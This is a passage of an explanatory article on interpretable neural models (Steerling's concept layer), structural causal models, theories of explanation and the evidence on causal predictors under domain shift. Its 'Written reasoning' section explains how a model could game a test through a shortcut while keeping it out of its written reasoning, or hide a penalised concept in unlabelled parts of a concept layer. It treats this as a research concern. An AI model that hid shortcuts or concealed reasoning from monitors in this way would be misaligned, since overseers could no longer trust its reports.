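The residual accounts for about 12% of the total size of these terms in the base model and 11% in the version trained to follow instructions. The remaining 88% or so includes the unlabelled concepts, so concepts that had a human-readable name from the start account for less than that.

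The 12% can also understate how much the residual matters, because it is calculated from the sizes of the contributions without their signs. Suppose the labelled concepts add 6 to a token's score, the unlabelled ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1. The residual is only 8% of the total size, but it accounts for half of the final score of 2.

The split covers only the last step. The layers that compute $h$ are as opaque as in any other transformer, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The three parts would add up to $h$ whatever the concepts meant, so the value of the explanation depends on whether the concepts' labels are accurate. An AI judge compared each label with the tokens that its concept makes more likely and gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5. Training the model to follow instructions nearly doubled a measure of the overlap between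 the labelled and unlabelled parts, so some information that belongs under a label may be in the unlabelled part.

### What the concept layer costs

All the figures for Steerling come from Guide Labs, its developer. Madsen and colleagues trained small ordinary models and matching ones with a concept layer, over a thousandfold range of compute. They conclude that the layer adds a small penalty to loss, which stays fixed as compute increases. One reason is that the concept list stays the same size while the rest of the network grows. The layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters, and about 4% of Steerling.

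The evidence that the penalty doesn't grow is encouraging, but the fitted curves are a poor guide to its eventual size. They imply that adding concepts lowers the best achievable loss from 1.86 to 1.19, and there is no obvious reason for such a large gain. The smallest concept models probably did badly because the concept list took up most of their parameters, which makes the improvement with scale look too steep. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in the slopes. Their best curve also predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was 2.72.

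They also compared Steerling with open models of similar size from other developers, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute:

| Average score | Steerling-8B | Mean of the other models | Best of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, seven benchmarks | 51.6 | 57.8 | 67.3 |
| Instruction-following models, six benchmarks | 33.6 | 45.4 | 55.4 |

The base model is about 10% below the mean, which is the gap Guide Labs emphasizes. For the instruction-following version, the gap is 26%. Neither figure isolates the concept layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in compute and training data. Steerling's first training run included little mathematics and code, and it hid too much of the text from the model in its later stages, which lowered scores on knowledge questions until a second run corrected the problem. An otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the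 concept layer would be a much better comparison.

A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence. Madsen and colleagues removed the residual from a model with just over a billion parameters, so that only concepts could reach the output. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing, and the researchers decided to keep the residual.

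### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning seems like an ideal explanation, since it is in plain language and usually improves the answers to hard questions. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, it can also affect the answer, because the model uses the text it has already written as input.

But the written reasoning may not be faithful. Madsen and colleagues point out that nothing in ordinary training ties it to the computation inside the network. A model may need to write down the steps of a long calculation, but for an easy question it can write a plausible argument that doesn't reflect how it reached the answer.

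Training could make this worse. If developers penalize a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as looking up the answer to a test, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. The penalty depends only on the text, so it doesn't favour either option. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning might then think it had improved when it hadn't.

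The same thing could happen to a concept layer. Madsen and colleagues suggest that future training could reward a model for using some concepts and not others. A model trained this way might learn to represent a penalized concept in the unlabelled part or the residual, where no label would identify it.

### Performance or compute?

The sparse models and the ParityTransformer matched dense models' losses by using more compute, which suggests that the trade-off is mainly between transparency and compute, at least for small models. But compute is limited, and a model that needs more of it will predict worse on the same budget. In the experiments by Madsen and colleagues, the loss of ordinary autoregressive language models fell roughly in proportion to $C^{-0.06}$, where $C$ is the compute. A design that needs 100 times as much compute to match their loss would therefore have a loss $100^{0.06}\approx1.32$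 times as high on the same budget.

| Design | Compute for the same loss | Loss for the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| ParityTransformer | 8 to 14 times as much | 13–17% higher |
| Weight-sparse transformer | 100 to 1,000 times as much | 32–51% higher |

These estimates are rough because they apply a curve from one set of models to others, but the differences are large. Mack and colleagues trained two dense models for comparison, and the one with 203 million parameters had a loss only 11% higher than the one with 1.3 billion.

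More compute might not remove the whole trade-off, either. Longer training made the sparse models' circuits larger, and removing Steerling's residual made a model of the same size predict worse. Nobody has shown that more compute would fix these problems. The evidence so far suggests that transparency takes more compute and reduces performance, by amounts that depend on how much of the network people want to read. Making the last step readable seems to take little extra compute, since Steerling's concept layer would take up less than 1% of the parameters at the size of the leading models. Making the connections readable throughout the network takes much more, and researchers have done it only in small models.

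Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it could widen as models grow. Closing the gap would still explain only the model. For example, a labelled concept for asthma would not reveal the role of intensive care.

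## What a causal model is and what it can explain

To reveal the role of intensive care, a model has to include it, along with how hospitals decide who gets it and what it does for patients. A structural causal model is a way of writing this down. It has one equation per variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and some noise:

$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, u_i).$$

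The direct causes, or parents, of $v_i$ are $\mathrm{pa}_i$, and the noise term $u_i$ stands for everything outside the model that affects $v_i$. The full definition in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) also includes a probability distribution for the noise. The equations use an arrow instead of an equals sign because the dependence runs one way. Changing a cause changes its effect, but forcing the effect to some value doesn't change the cause.

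The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It leaves out the equations, so different models can share a graph. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) imagine two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. In one version, either match is enough to burn the forest down, and in the other it takes both. Both versions have the same graph, with an arrow from each match to the fire. But if one arsonist had stayed at home, the forest would have survived only in the version that needs both matches.

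### The pneumonia case with invented numbers

The following numbers are invented to show how such a model works:

| | Share sent to intensive care | Risk of death with it | Risk of death without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 6% | 20% |
| No asthma | 10% | 4% | 12% |

Intensive care helps both groups, and asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous with or without it. Let $A$ be 1 for patients with asthma, $C$ be 1 for those who get intensive care, and $D$ be 1 for those who die. The equations are

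$$A \leftarrow U_A,$$
$$C \leftarrow 1 \text{ if } U_C < s(A), \text{ otherwise } 0,$$
$$D \leftarrow 1 \text{ if } U_D < r(A,C), \text{ otherwise } 0,$$

where $s(A)$ is the share sent to intensive care, $r(A,C)$ is the risk of death, and $U_C$ and $U_D$ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The graph has arrows from asthma to care, from asthma to death and from care to death.

If the hospital carries on as usual, the death rates are

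$$\text{asthma: } 0.9\times 6\% + 0.1\times 20\% = 7.4\%,$$
$$\text{no asthma: } 0.1\times 4\% + 0.9\times 12\% = 11.2\%.$$

A predictor that takes asthma as its only input and learns from enough of these patients will output risks of 7.4% and 11.2%. Anyone could follow it, and no other predictor with that input could do better on patients from the same hospital. But a doctor deciding whom to send home needs to know the risk without intensive care, which this predictor does not estimate.

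In the causal model, we can get this from an intervention, written $do(C=0)$. We replace the equation for care with $C \leftarrow 0$ and leave the other two equations unchanged. The risks are then 20% with asthma and 12% without, so the asthmatics, who were the safer group, are now at higher risk.

The observed death rates of 7.4% and 11.2% aren't enough to calculate the rates of 20% and 12% that would occur if everyone went home. A hospital where asthma protected people and intensive care did nothing could have the same observed rates, and its rates would stay the same if everyone went home. Being able to read the predictor doesn't help, because it doesn't contain the information needed to tell these two cases apart.

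The causal model also covers milder interventions. If a shortage of beds meant that only half of the asthmatics got intensive care, their death rate would be 13%. Asthma looks protective only if more than about 63% of asthmatics get intensive care. The asthma curve in the readable pneumonia model couldn't provide this kind of domain explanation.

The philosophers Hitchcock and Woodward have in mind an ideal intervention that affects the outcome only through the variable it changes. Researchers try to approximate this in controlled experiments, but real interventions rarely meet the condition. Closing an intensive care unit might not meet it, because the unit's nurses could move to the ordinary wards and improve the care there.

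### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this framework, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels:

| Level | Example | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How often do asthmatics die? | $P(D{=}1 \mid A{=}1)$ |
| Doing | How often would they die if nobody got intensive care? | $P(D{=}1 \mid do(C{=}0), A{=}1)$ |
| Imagining | Would this asthmatic, who got intensive care and lived, have died without it? | $P(D_{C=0}{=}1 \mid A{=}1, C{=}1, D{=}0)$ |

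The question about imagining is a counterfactual, because it supposes something that contradicts what happened. We can answer it from the equations in three steps:

1. Use what happened to narrow down the noise. The patient survived with a 6% risk of death, so $U_D$ must have been at least 0.06.
2. Replace the equation for care with $C \leftarrow 0$.
3. Run the model again with the same noise. The patient now dies if $U_D$ is below 0.20.

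The chance that $U_D$ lies between 0.06 and 0.20, given that it is at least 0.06, is $0.14/0.94$, or about 15%.

Even a perfect experiment couldn't confirm this answer. Suppose the equation for death used one random number for patients in intensive care and a separate one for everybody else. Every possible trial would still produce the same death rates. But a patient's survival in intensive care would no longer be evidence of how that patient would have done elsewhere, and the answer would be 20%.

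Bareinboim and colleagues invented an example in which a drug is associated with higher survival but would lower survival if everyone took it. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The difference arises because some patients have a natural resistance to the disease that nobody has recorded. Only resistant patients get high blood pressure, the symptom that leads doctors to prescribe the drug, and the drug saves resistant patients but kills the rest. The counterfactuals show that the doctors were prescribing it well. The drug would have saved only about 2% of the untreated patients who died, and it would have killed about 90% of the untreated patients who lived.

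### Why more data doesn't settle it

Hospital records usually show who went to intensive care. A predictor given this input would learn all four risks in the invented table, and we could set the input to "no" and get risks of 20% and 12%. Those risks would be correct if the three equations describe the hospital.

But the same records could come from a different hospital. Suppose that intensive care does nothing, and doctors reserve it for patients who are strong enough to have a good chance anyway. Among asthmatics, 90% are strong and have a 6% risk of death, while 10% are frail and have a 20% risk. Among the others, 10% are strong with a 4% risk and 90% are frail with a 12% risk. Nobody records who is frail. Every figure in the records is the same as before, but if nobody got intensive care, the death rates would stay at 7.4% and 11.2%. Collecting the same data on more patients wouldn't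 help us tell the two hospitals apart.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this is the normal situation. Their causal hierarchy theorem means that observational data alone almost never determine what would happen under an intervention, and that experiments alone almost never determine counterfactuals. For any causal model, there is another that produces the same observations but gives different results under some intervention. Counterfactuals have exceptions, such as models in which one variable always copies another, but these are so rare that a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has no chance of being one.

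*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies how far someone has to go beyond observation to tell apart models that produce the same observations. Conversely, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that models can respond identically to interventions but produce different observations. In the pneumonia example, we could know all four risks from trials and still be unable to predict how many asthmatics will die next year, because that also depends on how many of them the hospital sends to intensive care.

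The theorem concerns data without assumptions, so causal inference is still possible when we can make some. If we know enough about the hospital to draw the graph, and are confident that nothing unrecorded affects both care and death, we can calculate 20% and 12% from the records. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for using a graph to turn questions about interventions into questions about data, where possible. A randomised trial would remove the need to assume anything about frailty, but Cooper and colleagues rejected one as unethical for pneumonia patients.

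Medical records pose a further problem because they show a patient's body only through the care process, such as the tests doctors chose to order. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) proves that, in the setting it studies, records don't determine how an outcome depends on the patient's underlying physiology. So they can't determine what would happen if the physiology changed. A causal model of a hospital therefore needs knowledge that isn't in the hospital's database.

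### The case for causal models

Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, makes a case for causal models using the example of a self-driving car. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. To judge whether the car is safe, engineers also need to know how the risk changes when visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades, and Zou argues that this requires causal reasoning.

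The broader hope is that a causal model can both explain a domain and predict it. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Explaining an outcome means answering what-if questions about it.
2. A causal model consists of separate mechanisms, so people can read it one part at a time.
3. The mechanisms stay the same when conditions change, so the model keeps predicting well.

The claim about stability mainly concerns prediction, and testing it requires data from changed conditions. The claims that matter for explanation are those about what-if questions and about reading.

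### Explaining as answering what-if questions

On an older philosophical account, we explain an event by deriving it from laws of nature and the circumstances. But some derivations that fit this account aren't explanations. From the length of a flagpole's shadow and the position of the sun, we can derive the height of the pole, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* discusses a similar case, in which a man takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. We could derive this from the fact that nobody who takes the pills as directed gets pregnant, but the pills don't explain it.

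In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) proposes that an explanation should show how the outcome would change if the circumstances changed. This criterion resolves both examples. Lengthening the pole would lengthen the shadow, but moving a lamp to lengthen the shadow would not change the pole's height, and the man would still not get pregnant if he stopped taking the pills. A structural causal model is well suited to giving such explanations because each intervention on it shows what would happen under a particular change.

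A simple what-if test can miss causes, though. If two arsonists each drop a match in a forest and either match is enough to burn it down, the forest would still have burned if only one of them had dropped a match, so neither match passes the test. Halpern and Pearl therefore allow us to change other variables as well. If the second arsonist had dropped no match, the fire would have depended on the first one's match, so that match counts as a cause.

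They also distinguish a cause from an explanation, which depends on what the listener already knows. In an example they borrow, Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. Someone who knows only about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer, while someone who already knows this needs to hear about his job.

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) point out that the what-if account leaves open which what-if questions matter most. They address this by modelling a conversation in which a speaker chooses what to say based on how the listener will interpret it. When Alice tells Bob that she is tanned because she was in Rome, he can work out that it was sunny there and that she spent time outside. If he knows that it rained in Rome all week, the same answer puzzles him.

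A causal model of a hospital could answer thousands of what-if questions, but most of the answers would be useless to any particular doctor. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, place causal explanations towards the better end of an informal scale, but they treat knowledge of the person receiving the explanation as a separate requirement. This seems right, because someone still has to choose which of the model's answers are relevant to that person.

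*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) raises a more serious difficulty. On Woodward's account, an explanation is better if it answers more what-if questions. Newton's law of gravity explains how a stone falls better than Galileo's law does, since it also covers what would happen if the Earth were heavier. But a more detailed model can always answer more questions, so the best explanation of anything would be the most detailed one. A model of every molecule in the asthmatics' lungs would count as a better explanation than the three equations, although it would be hopeless at explaining why these patients lived.

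The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Woodward one reply, that coarse variables can make finer ones irrelevant. Once we know a gas's temperature and pressure, learning the motions of its molecules adds almost nothing to what we know about its other large-scale properties. The encyclopedia also notes that each cancer-causing substance in cigarette smoke accounts for only some cases of lung cancer, while smoking makes a difference to most of them. These are good reasons to prefer coarse variables where they exist, but counting what-if questions doesn't show us how to find them. For explaining things to people, a better standard may be how many useful questions we can answer with a model, relative to its size.

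### Explanations without causes

Some explanations don't seem to be causal. *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (Lange, 2013) gives the example of a mother who fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 isn't divisible by three. Likewise, nobody has ever untied a trefoil knot without cutting it, because doing so is mathematically impossible.

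Lange's best-known example is the puzzle of whether anyone could walk through Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. The bridges connected four areas of land. Five bridges touched one area, and three touched each of the others. A walker leaves an area as often as she enters it, except where the walk starts or ends, so at most two areas can have an odd number of bridges. All four areas in Königsberg had an odd number, so the walk was impossible.

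Lange argues that such explanations work by showing that the outcome was more necessary than any causal law could make it. The strawberries would not divide evenly even if the laws of physics were different.

The philosopher Michael Strevens disagrees. He thinks that the mathematics only represents limits on causal processes, such as the routes that a walker's legs can take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this view in the strawberry case, because the strawberries' indivisibility doesn't seem to come from the structure of any process. Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object that Lange's account runs into the flagpole problem because it leaves out the direction of explanation. If a mother shares her strawberries equally among three children, we can infer that she didn't have 23, but her success doesn't explain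 how many she had.

These examples count against the causal part of the premise more than the what-if part. The mother would have succeeded with 24 strawberries. If the town had demolished one bridge, two areas would have had an even number of bridges and the walk would have been possible. The town could have done this, so it is an intervention in the ordinary sense, but the link between the bridges and the walk is mathematical.

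In other cases nobody could intervene. Given some natural assumptions, planets can have stable orbits in three dimensions of space but not in four or more. The number of dimensions seems to explain something about orbits, and we can ask what would happen in four, but we can't add one. Woodward (2018), in *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, explores the idea that explanations can answer what-if questions without the answers having to be about interventions. Saatsi and Pexton (2013), in *Reassessing Woodward's account of explanation*, reach a similar view by considering Kleiber's law, which relates animals' metabolic rates to their body mass. They argue that an explanation of this kind of regularity doesn't have to get its explanatory power from causes.

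The hardest cases for the what-if account may be explanations of why something *doesn't* matter. Magnets and fluids behave in very similar ways near certain critical temperatures. Physicists explain this with renormalisation, which shows that most microscopic details have no effect on this behaviour. Woodward considers dropping the what-if requirement to accommodate such cases. This is arguably unnecessary, since "nothing would change" is also an answer to a what-if question.

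So the premise seems roughly right, but it doesn't show that every explanation comes from a causal model. This gap matters little for most questions about pneumonia, where people want to know what a treatment does, but more in physics, as with the orbits and the magnets.

### Reading a causal model part by part

Halpern and Pearl describe each equation as a distinct mechanism that an outside action can change without altering the others. Different people can therefore check different equations. In the pneumonia example, a lung specialist can check the risks and a manager who knows how the hospital allocates its beds can check the shares, and neither needs the other's knowledge. The weights in an ordinary neural network can't be divided up for checking in this way.

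However, a reader can understand each equation and still miss a variable's overall effect. The equation for death shows only that asthma raises the risk, by 8 points without intensive care and by 2 points with it. But asthma also gets people into intensive care, which lowers their risk by more than asthma raises it, so under the hospital's usual practice asthma lowers the risk of death by 3.8 points overall. To work this out, a reader has to combine both paths from asthma to death, which is easy with three variables but soon becomes hard with more.

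The 1997 pneumonia network had 63 inputs, and a loop-free causal graph with that many variables can have up to 1,953 arrows. Even a graph with few arrows can have complicated equations, since a variable with ten yes-or-no causes may need a table of 1,024 risks, one for each combination of causes.

Experiments suggest that even much smaller graphs can lead people to make worse decisions. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 people recruited online how a new college student could best avoid gaining weight. Of those who got no extra information, 88.8% chose the correct answer, maintaining a healthy diet, compared with 80.1% of those who saw a simple causal diagram of what affects body weight. In another experiment, this time about diabetes, causal information helped people with no experience of the disease but made people with experience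 do worse.

These results are weaker evidence against readability than they look. Nearly everyone already knew the answer about diet, so the diagram could do little to improve their answers. The task also tested whether people gave good advice, which doesn't reliably show whether they understood the diagram. A later experiment by Zheng and colleagues indicated that participants could use causal models, and that the problem may have been how the diagrams fitted with their existing beliefs.

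Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, tested the effect of a causal diagram's size more directly. They simplified a British government map of the causes of obesity, which has over 100 variables, into a diagram that was still complex. Participants who saw only the few arrows relevant to each question made better decisions than those who saw the whole diagram every time. Highlighting the relevant path in the complex diagram also helped, while adding even a little irrelevant information to a small diagram made decisions worse. When participants could choose how much information they got, those who picked the most complex version did worse.

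This supports a more modest claim, that people can read a causal model part by part if someone first picks out the right part. Picking it out is easier in a causal graph than in most models, because a program can follow the arrows and discard every variable irrelevant to the question. Simplifying the whole graph is harder.

The equations in a structural causal model can also be opaque, because the definition allows any function, including a neural network. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022), for example, uses diffusion models, a kind of neural network also used to generate images.

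A neural network can even count as a causal model of itself. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write a small network with four inputs, eight hidden neurons and one output as a causal model with 13 variables. Each neuron has an equation, and fixing its value is an intervention. A language model with billions of weights could be written the same way. We could then answer any what-if question about the network's calculations exactly, by changing a neuron's value and rerunning the network, but the network would be no easier to understand. The causal model would also describe only the network, not the patients or texts it makes predictions about.

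Putting a model in causal form therefore doesn't make it readable. Like a decision tree or a linear model, a causal model is readable only if it has few enough parts, variables with a plain meaning, and simple equations.

A causal model with an opaque equation can still be useful. Suppose we kept the pneumonia graph but replaced the table of risks with boosted trees that use 60 more facts about each patient. The graph would still show that asthma acts partly through intensive care, and we could still set care to zero and calculate who would be in danger at home. But the graph would not explain why one asthmatic's risk was 9% and another's 35%. A doctor who wanted to know that would need a post-hoc explanation of the trees.

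## Whether causal models predict as well as unrestricted ones

The remaining premise in the case for causal models is that mechanisms stay the same when conditions change, so a model built from them keeps predicting well. If the invented hospital ran short of intensive-care beds, for example, a predictor that uses only asthma would become wrong, while one that uses both asthma and intensive care would stay correct.

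### The invariance argument

Domain generalisation means training a model in some settings, such as a few hospitals or US states, to predict in others. According to the invariance argument, such a model should predict an outcome from its direct causes. A new setting may change those causes or the things the outcome affects, but the probability of each outcome given its direct causes stays the same as long as the outcome's own equation does. If the model uses other inputs, the corresponding probabilities may change even when that equation doesn't.

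Suppose $X$ is the severity of a patient's infection, $Y$ is how ill the patient becomes, and $S$ is a blood marker that responds to the illness:

$$Y \leftarrow X + U_Y, \qquad S \leftarrow aY + U_S.$$

$X$ and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and $a=1$ in the training data. The best prediction from $X$ alone is $X$ itself, with a squared error of 1. If we also use the marker, the best prediction is $(X+S)/2$, and the error falls to 0.5. Now suppose that a new treatment changes how the marker responds to illness, and we keep the old weights. The error becomes

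$$\frac{(1-a)^2+(2-a)^2+1}{4}.$$

| New value of $a$ | $X$ alone | $X$ and $S$, old weights | $X$ and $S$, weights corrected for $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.50 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.50 | 0.50 |

With the old weights, using the marker gives a lower error than ignoring it when $a$ is between about 0.38 and 2.62. The marker could lose more than half of its response to illness and still improve the prediction. Using only the cause is better when the shift is large enough to move $a$ outside this range.

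The theory behind the argument shows that predicting from $X$ alone gives the smallest possible worst-case error if $a$ can take any value, because a predictor that gives $S$ any fixed nonzero weight could then have an arbitrarily large error. This doesn't mean that $X$ alone will predict best in a particular new hospital.

The corrected weights in the last column come from the full causal model. Its two equations imply that the best prediction is $(X+aS)/(1+a^2)$, so a causal model can use effects as well as causes. Someone who has the full model and knows the new value of $a$ can substitute it into this formula, and the error never exceeds 1. Restricting a predictor to causes is a precaution for people who don't know what will change.

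Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned invariance into a way of finding causes in 2016. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

1. Collect data from several settings.
2. For every possible set of inputs, test whether the relationship between those inputs and the outcome is the same in all the settings.
3. Keep only the inputs that appear in every set that passes.

Suppose two hospitals differ only in $a$. Both sets that contain $S$ fail the test, and $X$ by itself passes. The empty set also passes, because patients are equally ill in both hospitals, so no input appears in every passing set and the method returns nothing. It would find $X$ if the hospitals also differed in how severe their patients' infections were. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, note that empty or nearly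 empty answers are common in practice, and they found no set that passed on a gene-expression dataset.

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids testing every set. It trains a network to turn the inputs into features for which the same final step works best in every setting. In the example, the best prediction is $0.5X+0.5S$ when $a=1$ and $0.2X+0.4S$ when $a=2$. A network that ignores $S$ avoids this difference. Researchers later found important cases in which the method fails and proposed several variants.

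### When the true model predicts worse

A correct causal model can predict worse than an incorrect one, even when new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), by the statistician Galit Shmueli, makes this point. A model's error on new cases includes the error from estimating its weights, and a true model may have too many weights to estimate accurately from the available data.

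For example, suppose illness depends strongly on one cause and weakly on another, which has a weight of 0.1. Both causes and the noise have variance 1. Leaving out the weak cause raises the squared error by $0.1^2=0.01$. Including it means estimating one more weight from $n$ patients, which raises the error by roughly $1/n$. With 50 patients that is 0.02, so the false model, which leaves out the weak cause, predicts better. The true model needs about 100 patients to predict as well. If the two causes have a correlation of 0.9, the false model can use the strong cause to predict most of the weak one's effect. Leaving out the weak cause then raises the squared error by only 0.0019, and the true model needs more than 500 patients to predict as well as the false one.

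The false model is a worse domain explanation, because it attributes most of the weak cause's effect to the strong one. According to Shmueli, it can still predict better than the true model when data are noisy, effects are small, inputs are correlated and cases are few, all of which are common in medicine. More data removes this disadvantage of the true model, but the disadvantage of ignoring $S$ would remain even with unlimited data.

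### Sixteen tests on real data

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested the invariance argument on 16 classification tasks, using tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset came divided into settings, so they could train models in some and test them in others. In the diabetes task, for example, the settings were groups of people of different races.

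The researchers chose the causal inputs by hand, using published research, information from government institutions and advice from a medical practitioner. They counted an input as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A larger set of "arguably causal" inputs also included those that plausibly affect the outcome, and those that affect it but may also be affected by it. For diabetes, they classed education, sex, marital status and past smoking as causal. They classed obesity and diet as only arguably causal, since people with diabetes have reasons to change what they eat. They classed high blood pressure and high cholesterol as "anti-causal", meaning effects of diabetes.

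| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each set of inputs, the researchers trained boosted trees, neural networks and models using methods designed to cope with shifts in the data, about 42,000 models in all. They picked the best models by accuracy on held-out data from the training settings.

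Allowing for the margin of error, models with all the inputs were the most accurate on all 16 tasks, in both the training settings and the new ones. Models with the arguably causal inputs were also more accurate than those with the strictly causal inputs on all 16 tasks. On seven tasks, models with only the causal inputs did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

Causal features lowered accuracy and did not make it more stable. On seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less between old and new settings when models used all inputs. Causal features had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, because the model gave everyone the same prediction. Adding anti-causal inputs, which are effects of the outcome, to the causal ones improved accuracy in new settings on all five tasks that had them.

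Invariant risk minimisation and related methods did not improve on ordinary models with the arguably causal inputs in any of the eight tasks that had enough training settings to use them. To check for mistakes in how they had classified the inputs, Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the inputs on each task. Almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions were all in the task of predicting whether students answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in new settings. That skill clearly affects the answer, so these exceptions don't favour causal features either.

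The comparison is harsh on the smallest sets, because a model with five inputs has much less information than one with 7,491, whatever the causal roles of those inputs. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give average accuracies for boosted trees on several of the same tasks, which help to separate the two effects:

| Inputs | Training settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
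| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% |

In new settings, dropping the inputs that are probably not causes lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and dropping the doubtful ones as well lowered it by another 6.8. Most of the loss therefore came from requiring near-certainty that an input is a cause. With three of the other four methods tested, models were slightly more accurate in new settings with only the arguably causal inputs than with all inputs. Reddy and colleagues didn't tune the models for these averages, so differences of under a point mean little. But the averages suggest that keeping every arguably causal input and dropping the rest may reduce accuracy very little. They still don't show the large gain expected from the invariance argument.

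### Why causal features didn't help

Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt its assumptions hold for data like theirs. The theory assumes that the inputs include every direct cause, that the equation for the outcome stays the same, and that other variables may change by any amount. They point out that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be the same everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

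*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the three datasets with the largest gaps between causal features and all features. Many of the inputs marked as causal, including race and place of birth in the income data, were the ones whose relationship with the outcome changed most between settings. For many of the non-causal inputs, that relationship barely changed, so a model could safely rely on them. Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data in which the non-causal relationships reversed in the new setting. The causal predictor did better on these data, as it does in the blood-marker example when $a=-1$.

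They conclude that the 16 tasks don't refute the theory, because either some labels were wrong or unrecorded variables interfered. This defence is fair, but it makes the theory harder to use. If careful researchers with expert advice can't pick out the inputs with stable relationships, a hospital or a company probably can't either. Testing directly which relationships are stable would help, but that requires data from several settings, and it doesn't require any reference to causes.

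Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that affect both the inputs and the outcome. Suppose frailty, $U$, is unrecorded and makes both the infection and the resulting illness worse. A walking test, $W$, reflects frailty but has no effect on the illness:

$$X \leftarrow U + U_X, \qquad Y \leftarrow X + U + U_Y, \qquad W \leftarrow U + U_W.$$

All the noise terms and $U$ have variance 1. The squared error is 1.5 if we predict illness from the infection alone and 1.33 if we add the walking test. If patients in a new hospital are frailer by three units on average and we keep the old weights, the error rises to 3.75 with the infection alone but only to 2.33 with the walking test added. A rule of using only causes would discard the walking test because it doesn't cause illness, even though the test reduces the error more in the new hospital than in the original one.

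Reddy and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the graph, the most informative predictor in such cases has to learn relationships specific to each setting, not only those that hold everywhere. They also measured shifts in eight of the real datasets and found that the relationship between inputs and outcome had changed in all of them. Shifting confounders would produce such changes, but the changes could also have other causes. In their own example, US states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, which changes the equation for the outcome and would make a causal predictor fail even if no variables were hidden.

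*Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) proposes a way to correct boosted trees for hidden confounding without a list of causes. It changes the loss so that training is slower to pick up broad patterns shared by many inputs, because hidden confounders are likely to produce such patterns.

### Choosing with a few new cases

Often a hospital will have some labelled cases of its own, and it can use them to choose between a causal predictor and an unrestricted one. Kostin and colleagues worked out how many it needs, for linear models. Their main example has two causes of skin cancer and two symptoms. In the new population, both causes and one of the symptoms shift by $t$, in units of the noise's standard deviation, while the relationship between the cancer and the other symptom stays the same. The squared errors of models trained on the old population are:

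| Inputs | Error in the new population |
|---|---|
| Two causes | $1$ |
| Two causes and the stable symptom | $\tfrac12$ |
| Everything | $\tfrac13+\tfrac{t^2}{9}$ |

Using all the variables predicts best for shifts up to about 1.22. Above that, using the causes and the stable symptom predicts best. Using the causes alone is never best, and it does worse than using all the variables until the shift reaches about 2.45. The important property of a relationship is its stability, and the causal graph helps only by showing which relationships should be stable.

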